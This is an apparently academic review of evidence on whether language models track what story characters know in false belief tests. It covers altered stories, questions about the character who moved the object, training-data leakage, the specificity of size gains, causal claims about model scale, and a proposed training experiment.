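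Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated why the two models failed. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues added short phrases to the story, each supplying an inference the model might have missed, and collected 20 answers for each of 14 scenarios.

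| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little, and saying that she recognised its contents helped GPT-4 greatly. The last two rows are controls, which Pi and colleagues ran only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used. The "visualises" control produced about half of the improvement, so part of the benefit came from drawing attention to the contents or to Anna's mind.

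Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match familiar stories, because the added phrases did not make the stories more like Kosinski's originals. But "recognises what is inside" almost states what Anna believes. With that phrase, the model no longer has to infer that she knows what she has seen. The True Belief passages require this kind of inference, since they state only that Sean "watches" Anna move the book. A model that can't make it without help lacks part of the ability that the false belief task is meant to measure.

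Both models date from 2023, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* found that human accuracy also fell on the altered stories, although models did significantly worse.

### Asking about the character who moved the object

Ullman's last change, asking about Mark, tests whether a model tracks whose belief is in question. Rivière and colleagues made the same change to all 192 passages. In the story about David's wine, for example, the last sentence is now about Marta, who moved it, so End is always the right answer.

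OLMo 2 13B's answers about Marta also depended on what David knew. When David had missed the move, the odds of Start were about 2.5 times as high (a rise of 1.35 in base-2 log odds). Marta knows where the wine is in either case, so this difference can't be sensitivity to her knowledge. It looks more like a general tendency to treat a story with an absent character as one that involves a mistake.

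The same expectation would raise scores on the ordinary passages, where the question is about David and he really is mistaken. Subtracting one effect from the other gives a better measure of whether the model connects knowledge with the right person:

directed sensitivity = effect of David's knowledge on answers about David − effect of David's knowledge on answers about Marta

Rivière and colleagues don't report the first term for OLMo 2 13B. Across all 41 models in the earlier survey, Trott and colleagues found an average effect of 1.5 in natural logarithms. The 1.35 for Marta is 0.94 on that scale. OLMo 2 13B was the best model in the survey, so its first term is probably well above the average. The model therefore probably has some directed sensitivity, but the undirected part is too large to ignore.

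The only other model that favoured Start for Marta after "thinks" was the 14-million-parameter Pythia. The five models between it and OLMo 2 13B in size favoured End, the correct answer, but this doesn't mean they understood Marta better than OLMo 2 13B did. A model with a general bias towards End gets these passages right by default, and OLMo 2 7B, for example, names End in about three quarters of the ordinary passages. A comparison of sizes should therefore use the difference in the formula, not accuracy on the questions about Marta.

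People might also make some of these mistakes. Rivière and colleagues tested only models, but in the original study, attentive readers got 17% of the ordinary passages wrong and were also swayed by the verb "thinks". A reader who is swayed by a verb may still be able to reason about beliefs.

People's answers still depend far more on what the character knows than on the wording. In OLMo 2 13B at the end of its main training, the wording has about twice as much effect as the character's knowledge. In the 32B version, the character's knowledge has the larger effect, as we would expect if larger models relied more on the story and less on the verb. Asking the 32B model about Marta would be worthwhile.

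### Who put the object where

Working out where David will look requires knowing some basic facts about the story. Rivière and colleagues tested for this knowledge by adding four new endings to each of the 192 passages, for a total of 768. Two were about where the object was at the start and end of the story, and two were about who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second.

OLMo 2 13B learned to answer both questions about location earlier in training than the false belief task, and it answered them more accurately. A model with a fixed preference for one location would get only one of the two right, so this is good evidence that OLMo 2 13B tracks where the object is. The order of learning is also evidence against the idea that the model only recognises a plot, since we would expect this order if it built its answers about beliefs from facts about the scene.

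The results for people in the story were worse. The model usually identified who had moved the object, but throughout training it also favoured the mover when asked who had first put the object down. A model that always named Marta, the mover, would get every question about the mover right and every question about the first person wrong, so the model's success on questions about the mover may reflect only a response bias. The order of the names doesn't explain the bias, at least in the story that Rivière and colleagues reprint, because the last person named before the question is David.

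The two questions about people used different verbs, "put" and "moved", so Rivière and colleagues repeated the test at the end of main training with "put" in both. The bias remained. OLMo 2 13B can therefore often predict where David will look while failing to report that David put the wine in the garage. His belief depends on that fact, so the model may be reaching the right answer without using it. Alternatively, the information may be present, which Rivière and colleagues' other results do not rule out, but available for one kind of sentence and not for another.

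### Leaked passages and familiar plots

A model that saw a test during training could remember the answers. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, so scores could rise with model size even if sensitivity to knowledge did not. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says GPT-4's training data probably included older theory of mind tests. Shapira and colleagues found that the best models did better on older test sets, which could be because those sets were in the training data or because researchers have been writing harder tests.

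The best evidence against leakage of the 192 passages comes from Kouwenhoven and colleagues. They directly searched only the text used in the tuning stages of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, after excluding sources that were unlikely to contain the passages. They found no exact copies of the passages or questions in the remaining examples, about 437,000 for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3.

The data for the main training stage were too large to search in this way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues again set aside unlikely sources, such as code, mathematics and academic papers. For web pages, they checked whether Common Crawl, a large public archive, had saved pages from any of the known addresses where the test is stored. It had seven such records, but none contained the passages because the crawler hadn't saved the part of the page that displays the data. This check could have missed a copy at an unknown address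 or a paraphrase.

Memorised answers would still poorly explain OLMo 2's scores. At the end of its main training, the 32B model correctly answered only 35% of the True Belief passages with "thinks", about half the 7B model's score. A model that had memorised the answers should improve in both conditions.

Familiarity with the plot is harder to rule out, because the passages closely follow the classic test, which many textbooks and articles describe. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training models on text with all the standard false belief stories removed. If researchers trained models of several sizes this way and the larger ones still did better, the gain couldn't come from learning those stories. Steele and colleagues' painter task provides some indirect evidence against the familiarity explanation. When they changed only which painter Carol saw, two 7B models changed their answers in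 at least 99% of cases, although both versions had the same plot.

### Is the gain specific to beliefs?

Larger models are better at many things, including grammar. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) examined the internal vectors of 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each kind of grammatical error, they averaged the vectors of correct and incorrect sentences separately and used the difference between the two averages as a probe to classify new sentences. They then tested each probe on 40 sets of sentences, most of which contained other kinds of error.

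At the end of a sentence, the share of probes that worked ranged from 8% in the smallest Pythia model to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. Parameter count accounted for 59.0% of the variation between models there (a correlation of about 0.77) and 51.5% at the word where the sentence goes wrong (about 0.72). In the survey of 41 models, parameter count, training tokens and instruction tuning together accounted for 44% of the variation in false belief accuracy. The probe and survey results come from different samples and measures, but they give no reason to think size has a special connection with beliefs.

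Trott and colleagues' regression had no measure of general language ability. If the same models also took a language test, researchers could calculate how closely size and false belief accuracy are related among models with equal language scores. With S for size, B for false belief accuracy and L for language ability, this partial correlation is

r(S, B given L) = [r(S, B) − r(S, L) × r(L, B)] / √{[1 − r(S, L)²] × [1 − r(L, B)²]}

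Suppose size correlates at 0.60 with false belief accuracy and at 0.75 with language ability. If language ability and false belief accuracy correlate at 0.80, the partial correlation between size and false belief accuracy, controlling for language ability, is zero, and adding size to language ability doesn't improve predictions of false belief scores. If they correlate at 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.39, and much of the relationship remains.

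A result of zero after controlling for language would show that the gain from size isn't specific to beliefs, but not that there is no gain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite research that links children's success on false belief tasks to their mastery of certain forms of language, and models may learn to track beliefs partly by learning language. If they do, controlling for language would remove part of the real effect of size on sensitivity to knowledge.

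A grammar test is also quite different from the task. Rivière and colleagues' questions about where the object was would be a closer control, because they use the same passages and locations. If larger models improved more on questions about David's beliefs than on questions about the wine's location, better reading alone would be a weaker explanation.

EPITOME, a battery of six theory-of-mind tasks that Jones and colleagues gave to GPT-3, offers another comparison. This table shows accuracy on five of the tasks for the four base models, ordered by size from ada (the smallest) to davinci (the largest).

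| | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 51% | 46% | 48% | 60% | 83% |
| Nested mental states | 63% | 62% | 63% | 65% | 84% |
| Explaining white lies, sarcasm and the like | 19% | 31% | 48% | 75% | 86% |
| What "some" implies | 17% | 32% | 43% | 50% | 59% |
| What a number implies | 45% | 42% | 47% | 49% | 73% |
| Indirect requests | 58% | 50% | 47% | 47% | 63% |

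Accuracy rose significantly with size in four rows, but not for numbers or indirect requests. In the request task, somebody says that it is cold, and the model has to judge whether this is a request to turn on the heater. It probably isn't if the speaker knows the heater is broken. The number task also requires the model to consider what a speaker knows before interpreting a remark.

These results don't suggest that one ability to track mental states grows steadily with size. The largest gain, 56 points, was in explaining remarks that aren't literally true. The models had to write those explanations, so better writing could have raised their scores. General language ability doesn't predict the flat scores on other tasks very well either, although those tasks may just have been too hard for any GPT-3 model.

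Two comparisons within the battery come closer to testing specificity, though only in text-davinci-002. The model did no better than chance on statements with more than five nested levels of mental states ("Anne knows that Bob believes..."). Its accuracy didn't drop in this way on equally nested facts, such as who takes a class with whose sister, which suggests a difficulty with mental states in particular.

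The other comparison points towards general reading skill. In the sixth task, which uses a short story by Ernest Hemingway, the model scored 62% on questions about the characters' mental states, while people averaged 46%. The model also answered every factual question about the story correctly. The 55 people who did the same averaged 57% on the mental-state questions, and the model's score was exactly in the middle of theirs. Most of its apparent advantage over people disappeared once the comparison accounted for reading comprehension.

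### Behaviour and computation

Whether any of this counts as sensitivity to knowledge depends partly on the standard. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. A lookup table can give the right product for every pair of numbers it contains, but it doesn't multiply. If matching people's answers is enough, higher scores on the 192 passages count as greater sensitivity in themselves. Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard, under which the scores are only evidence about a process inside the model.

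A model's successes and failures on individual examples can both mislead. A model can be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Developers of closed models can also train them on published failures, which is called "training away" and fixes those examples without necessarily changing how the model works.

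A model can also fail an altered story for reasons other than an inability to reason about beliefs. The transparent-bag story requires some physical reasoning, and it still mentions a label. Readers normally assume that a writer mentions something because it matters, so they may give the label more weight than they would if they saw the bag themselves. Hu and colleagues therefore don't treat failure on altered stories as proof that a model can't reason about beliefs. This qualification of Ullman's 2023 argument is notable because he coauthored the later paper.

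These extra demands may be harder on small models, as Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank argued in earlier work. A small model might represent what Sean knows but lose track of a long passage before answering. If so, part of the rise in accuracy with size would come from larger models coping better with the test. Hu and colleagues recommend control conditions that measure each demand separately, along with human scores for the same items. For the 192 passages, the questions about Marta and about the object's location already provide some of those controls, and researchers could run them on all 41 models without writing new stories.

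## Which causal claims a sample of open-weight models can support

Further controls would show more precisely what larger models do better, but not whether size is the reason. Researchers draw four kinds of conclusions from these tests, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Some model that learned from text is sensitive to what a character knows | One sound case |
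| Among models like those tested, larger ones are more accurate | A sample that resembles the models in question |
| Making a given model larger would make it more sensitive | Training runs that differ only in size, or an adjustment for every other relevant difference |
| Text alone can't produce human-level sensitivity | An argument that also covers learners nobody has built |

### One sound case is enough

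One model is enough to show that learning from text sometimes produces sensitivity to what a character knows, so the sample need not be representative to support this claim. In the survey of 41 models, Trott and colleagues found 14 that passed their test, with likelihood ratios from 11.9 to 21.4. A passing model supports the claim only if it learned from text alone, did not train on the answers, and responds to the character's knowledge rather than to some other difference between the passages.

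The base version of OLMo 2 13B, one of the survey's best performers, learned only by predicting text, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no trace of the passages in its training data. However, the True Belief and False Belief passages differ in several words. Steele and colleagues' painter task largely avoids that weakness, and two 7B models nearly always followed a change in what Carol saw. These results are strong evidence that some models are sensitive to what others know.

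People can accept the results and still disagree about whether they show that models attribute beliefs. Trott and colleagues (2022) describe a "duck test" position, on which a model that behaves as if it tracks beliefs deserves the same credit that researchers give infants and apes. People who hold the opposite view think a model can't attribute beliefs because it lacks a body or a social life. No experiment could change their minds, because they would take any pass as evidence that the test is flawed.

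For everyone else, Trott and colleagues recommend varying the evidence, a strategy from research on animals. If an ape responds in the same way to closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, it probably treats all three as cases of not seeing. The passages and the painter task are a small start on doing the same for language models.

### Which models the sample represents

The claim that larger models score higher, among models like those tested, is a prediction that can be true whatever the cause. If developers always trained their larger models on better text, and the better text alone caused the higher scores, size would still help to pick the more accurate of two models. The prediction would fail only where larger models were not trained on better text.

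It is less clear which models the 41 represent. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability researchers have no clear idea what a representative sample would be. A model results from its architecture, initial parameters and training text. The possible combinations are practically endless, and developers have built only a few, mostly for particular research or commercial purposes. Trott mentions a similar problem in cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented.

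The survey's 41 models come from five families and don't include the strongest closed models. They also differ from a random sample of all downloadable models, which would probably contain many variants of a few popular ones. The survey's confidence interval for the slope on size treats the models as a random sample, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether other kinds of model follow the same trend.

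Developers also choose which models to release. Suppose they release a small model only if it is unusually good for its size, but release nearly every large model because it cost so much to train. The released small models would then be better than typical ones, and the slope among released models would be too flat. The opposite selection would make it too steep. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because failed training runs rarely become public.

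Some findings carry over between models better than others. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the preceding word, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training in runs of every size, but not consistently in the same layers. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. By analogy, the order in which OLMo 2 13B learned to answer questions about location and belief might carry over to other models better than the size at which OLMo 2 models start to score above chance.

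Predictions about larger models are most reliable when the training method stays the same. Delphi, a set of 88 training runs by Will Held and the Marin Community, uses a single method. *Meta Models* (2026) used the 81 smaller runs to estimate how well the seven largest would predict text. The average error was 0.0093 in natural-log units, although the largest run used 333 times as much compute as the largest of the 81.

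That success doesn't guarantee good predictions of false belief scores. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that such forecasts often fail when the training recipe changes, and that researchers can't study an ability that appears suddenly using only models too small to have it.

### What it means to make a model larger

König and colleagues define the effect of any change to a training recipe as a difference between two averages. For size, this gives

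effect of size = average sensitivity with more parameters − average sensitivity with the original number

Each average is taken over repeated runs of the same recipe, which vary randomly. The definition applies to one recipe at a time, so adding parameters could help OLMo 2 and have no effect on Pythia. Averaging over several families would hide that difference.

The definition is still incomplete. Compute depends on parameters times tokens, so a developer who doubles the parameters must either use more compute or train on less text. The table shows three ways to double a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy changes are invented, based on the assumptions that doubling the parameters alone adds 3 points, doubling the text alone adds 4, and the two gains add up.

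| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | – |
| Larger, same text | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ | +3 |
| Larger, same compute | 14 billion | 2 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | −1 |
| Larger, with twice the text | 14 billion | 8 trillion | 6.7 × 10²³ | +7 |

Accuracy falls in one of the three rows, although all three describe a larger model. A researcher who wants to know whether more parameters help a model use the same text needs the comparison with equal text, while a developer with a fixed budget needs the comparison with equal compute.

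Holding everything except size fixed would also put one of the models at a disadvantage. Larger models usually need a lower learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. An experimenter who used the same rate for both models might conclude that size hurts when the problem was a poorly chosen rate. It is better to choose a rule for adjusting such settings before the experiment starts.

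The regression in the 41-model survey includes the number of training tokens, so its coefficient for size is meant to compare models trained on the same amount of text. The 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 can be compared more directly, and the larger one does better.

OLMo 2's checkpoints also allow a rough comparison at equal compute. Going by the sizes in their names, the 7B model had used as much compute after about 570 billion tokens as the 1B model used in its whole run. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the 7B model's scores settled above chance at 300 billion tokens or later. The larger model may therefore already have been ahead at equal compute, although its scores were still fluctuating.

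### What to hold constant

Estimating a causal effect from existing models requires assumptions about what influences what. In one plausible account, a developer's resources and the project's date influence a model's size, the amount and quality of its training text, and its tuning. Size and text improve general language ability, which helps a model follow a story and so respond to what a character knows. Size may also increase this sensitivity in some way that doesn't depend on general language ability.

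If this account is right, researchers should hold some of these variables constant and leave others alone.

| Variable | Place among the causes | Hold it constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release date | Influence size and sensitivity | Yes |
| Quality of the text | Influences sensitivity and may vary with size | Yes |
| Amount of text | Influences sensitivity and often varies with size | Yes, to compare models with equal text |
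| Instruction tuning | Influences sensitivity and bias, and differs between developers | Yes, by comparing base models with base models |
| Compute | Follows from size and amount of text | Only in place of the amount of text |
| General language ability | Lies between size and sensitivity | No, for the total effect of size |

Researchers can't hold both training compute and the amount of training text constant when they study the effect of model size. Together these determine the number of parameters, so models that match on both are the same size.

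General language ability is a harder case. Suppose ten times as many parameters raise false-belief accuracy by 6 points through better language ability and by 2 points in other ways. A developer would gain the total effect of 8 points by making the model larger, but a regression that holds language ability constant should find only the 2. Both numbers are correct, but only the second measures whether size helps with false belief beyond improving language.

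Holding language ability constant can also create a new bias. Among models with equal language ability, the smaller ones must have made up for their size, perhaps with better training text. If better text also directly improves performance on false-belief tasks, the comparison favours the smaller models. Size could then appear to have no effect, or even a negative one, when its direct effect is positive.

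Any measure of general ability may also largely measure size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats size as a common cause of scores on many benchmarks. Its author suspects that the single "general factor" in earlier analyses is often a proxy for size. Controlling for such a factor would remove much of the effect of size that researchers want to estimate. The author also warns that the paper's own statistical model doesn't allow causal conclusions.

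Even with a good account of the causes, researchers can't correct for influences that nobody recorded. The assumption that no such influence remains is called exchangeability. It means that the smaller and larger models would have scored the same on average if they had all been the same size. König and colleagues stress that researchers can't test this assumption with data from existing models. Nobody knows, for example, how K2-V2 would have scored with a tenth of its 70 billion parameters.

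The 41-model survey is therefore better evidence that size predicts sensitivity than that size causes it. OLMo 2 provides better causal evidence because one developer made all four models and sensitivity rises with each increase in size. For that recipe, size probably has a positive effect between 1 and 32 billion parameters, but the strength of the effect is uncertain because each size had only one run and the models weren't all trained on the same amount of text.

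### From models to people

The claim that text alone can't produce human-level sensitivity covers every possible learner, including ones nobody has trained. The failure of 41 models therefore can't prove it, although one success would refute it. Even if the 41 models were independent random draws from a larger group, zero successes would be consistent with up to 7% of that group matching human sensitivity (at 95% confidence). If models from the same family are so similar that the sample is worth only nine independent models, the limit rises to 28%.

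In the abstract of their 2022 study, Trott and colleagues nevertheless concluded from GPT-3's shortfall that "other mechanisms are also responsible" for the human ability. This follows only if GPT-3 had learned everything relevant that can be learned from language. They partly acknowledge this condition in their discussion by limiting the conclusion to language statistics as GPT-3 reflects them. The 2026 survey suggests only that human reasoning "might well depend" on something else. Rivière and colleagues likewise claim only that language was insufficient for the models they tested.

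The evidence that text alone is not enough would be stronger if accuracy levelled off below the human score while model size and the amount of training text both kept growing. Adding more of either would then appear unable to close the gap, at least for that kind of model. The survey found no such plateau. Commercial models have matched people on other false belief tests, but their developers disclose too little about training to show that text alone was enough.

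Instruction tuning makes it harder to say what "text alone" means. In 2022, Trott and colleagues avoided models tuned with human feedback because their training signal arguably no longer comes purely from language statistics. If an instruction-tuned model in the 2026 survey had matched people, the tuning might have explained the result. Their failure is easier to interpret because it occurred despite the additional training. Success by a base model would be the clearest evidence that predicting text is enough.

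Another problem is that language models train on far more words than children hear. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by age ten. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times the upper estimate for age ten. OLMo 2 13B trained on 5 trillion tokens, about 34,000 times that estimate if a token averages three quarters of a word.

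Language models train on far more language than a child hears, so a model's success would show that language can be enough for some learner to become sensitive to what others know, but not that the amount a child hears would be enough. A model's failure would be some evidence that this sensitivity depends on more than language, such as social experience or an innate ability, but the model might just be a worse learner than a child. Children can see who is looking, who leaves and who is surprised while they hear words, so they may learn more from the same sentence.

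Brain size might matter too. Trott and colleagues suggest that a much larger learner might need less text, and cite an estimate of 150 trillion synapses in the adult human neocortex, about 850 times GPT-3's parameter count. They caution that synapses and parameters are hard to compare.

They propose training models on as much language as a child might realistically encounter. If such a model matched people, that would show that a child's experience of language could be enough in principle. Children might still reach the same answers in a different way.

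### An experiment that would measure the effect of size

Researchers could measure the effect of size directly by training models of several sizes on several amounts of the same text. The table shows the compute for one possible set of runs, in units of 10²² operations.

| | 0.3 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
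| 10 billion parameters | 1.8 | 6 | 18 |
| 30 billion parameters | 5.4 | 18 | 54 |

Comparing models down a column shows the effect of size when the amount of training text is equal. Comparing them along a diagonal shows the effect of size when compute is nearly equal, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the 3-billion model trained on 1 trillion and the 10-billion model trained on 0.3 trillion each use about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. Each run should complete its own training schedule, so that no model is an unfinished checkpoint. The models should not be fine-tuned, and each combination of size and token count needs at least three runs with different random seeds.

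The sample must include models large enough to score above chance. The smallest models here will probably score at chance, as OLMo 2 1B did. The interesting changes should appear among the larger models, which differ in the amount of training text as well as in size.

Half the runs should use text without stories in which somebody moves an object without another person seeing, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues proposed. Other documents would have to replace these stories so that both versions of the text have the same length. Deciding what to remove would be difficult, because fairy tales and comedies often have characters who don't know what others have done.

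The test should use many new scenarios, including versions that ask about the character who moved the object. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 3.6 percentage points with 192 independent passages and 1.1 points with 2,000. The existing passages use only 12 plots, so they are not independent, and their standard error is larger than 3.6 points.

With two versions of the text and three seeds, the full experiment takes 72 runs and about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A large company could afford the experiment, but few universities could. Leaving out the largest model size and the largest amount of text would cut the compute by about 90%, but then perhaps only the 10-billion-parameter models would score above chance.

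Several public collections of models already have part of this design. The repeated Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues cover several sizes, but all the models are too small. *DataDecide* (2025) combines 25 text datasets with 14 model sizes, but it only goes up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which is also too small.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the design. Its eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens, with the smaller collection contained in the larger), and the presence or absence of passages inserted to study memorisation. The researchers chose at random how often each passage appeared, up to 256 times, and removed 7,540 documents that matched the insertions.

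The same technique could replace the filter for false belief stories. Researchers could insert new stories into the training text at different rates and measure how much each additional exposure helps, without finding every such story already there. The existing *Hubble* models have one training run per combination of settings, and only the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens seems likely to score above chance.

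Delphi reaches larger sizes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes three runs per size for models with up to 9.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 160 billion tokens. The largest of these runs used about 10²² operations each, slightly less than OLMo 2 7B had used after 300 billion tokens, so they may end just before false belief scores begin to rise.

The largest Delphi model is well past that point. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, it has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, without instruction tuning. But only one run exists at that scale, and the recipe uses more text for larger models, so comparing Delphi's main sizes would measure the combined effect of parameters and text. Testing the Delphi and *Hubble* models on the 192 passages would require no new training and could show which sizes and amounts of text a full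 experiment should include.
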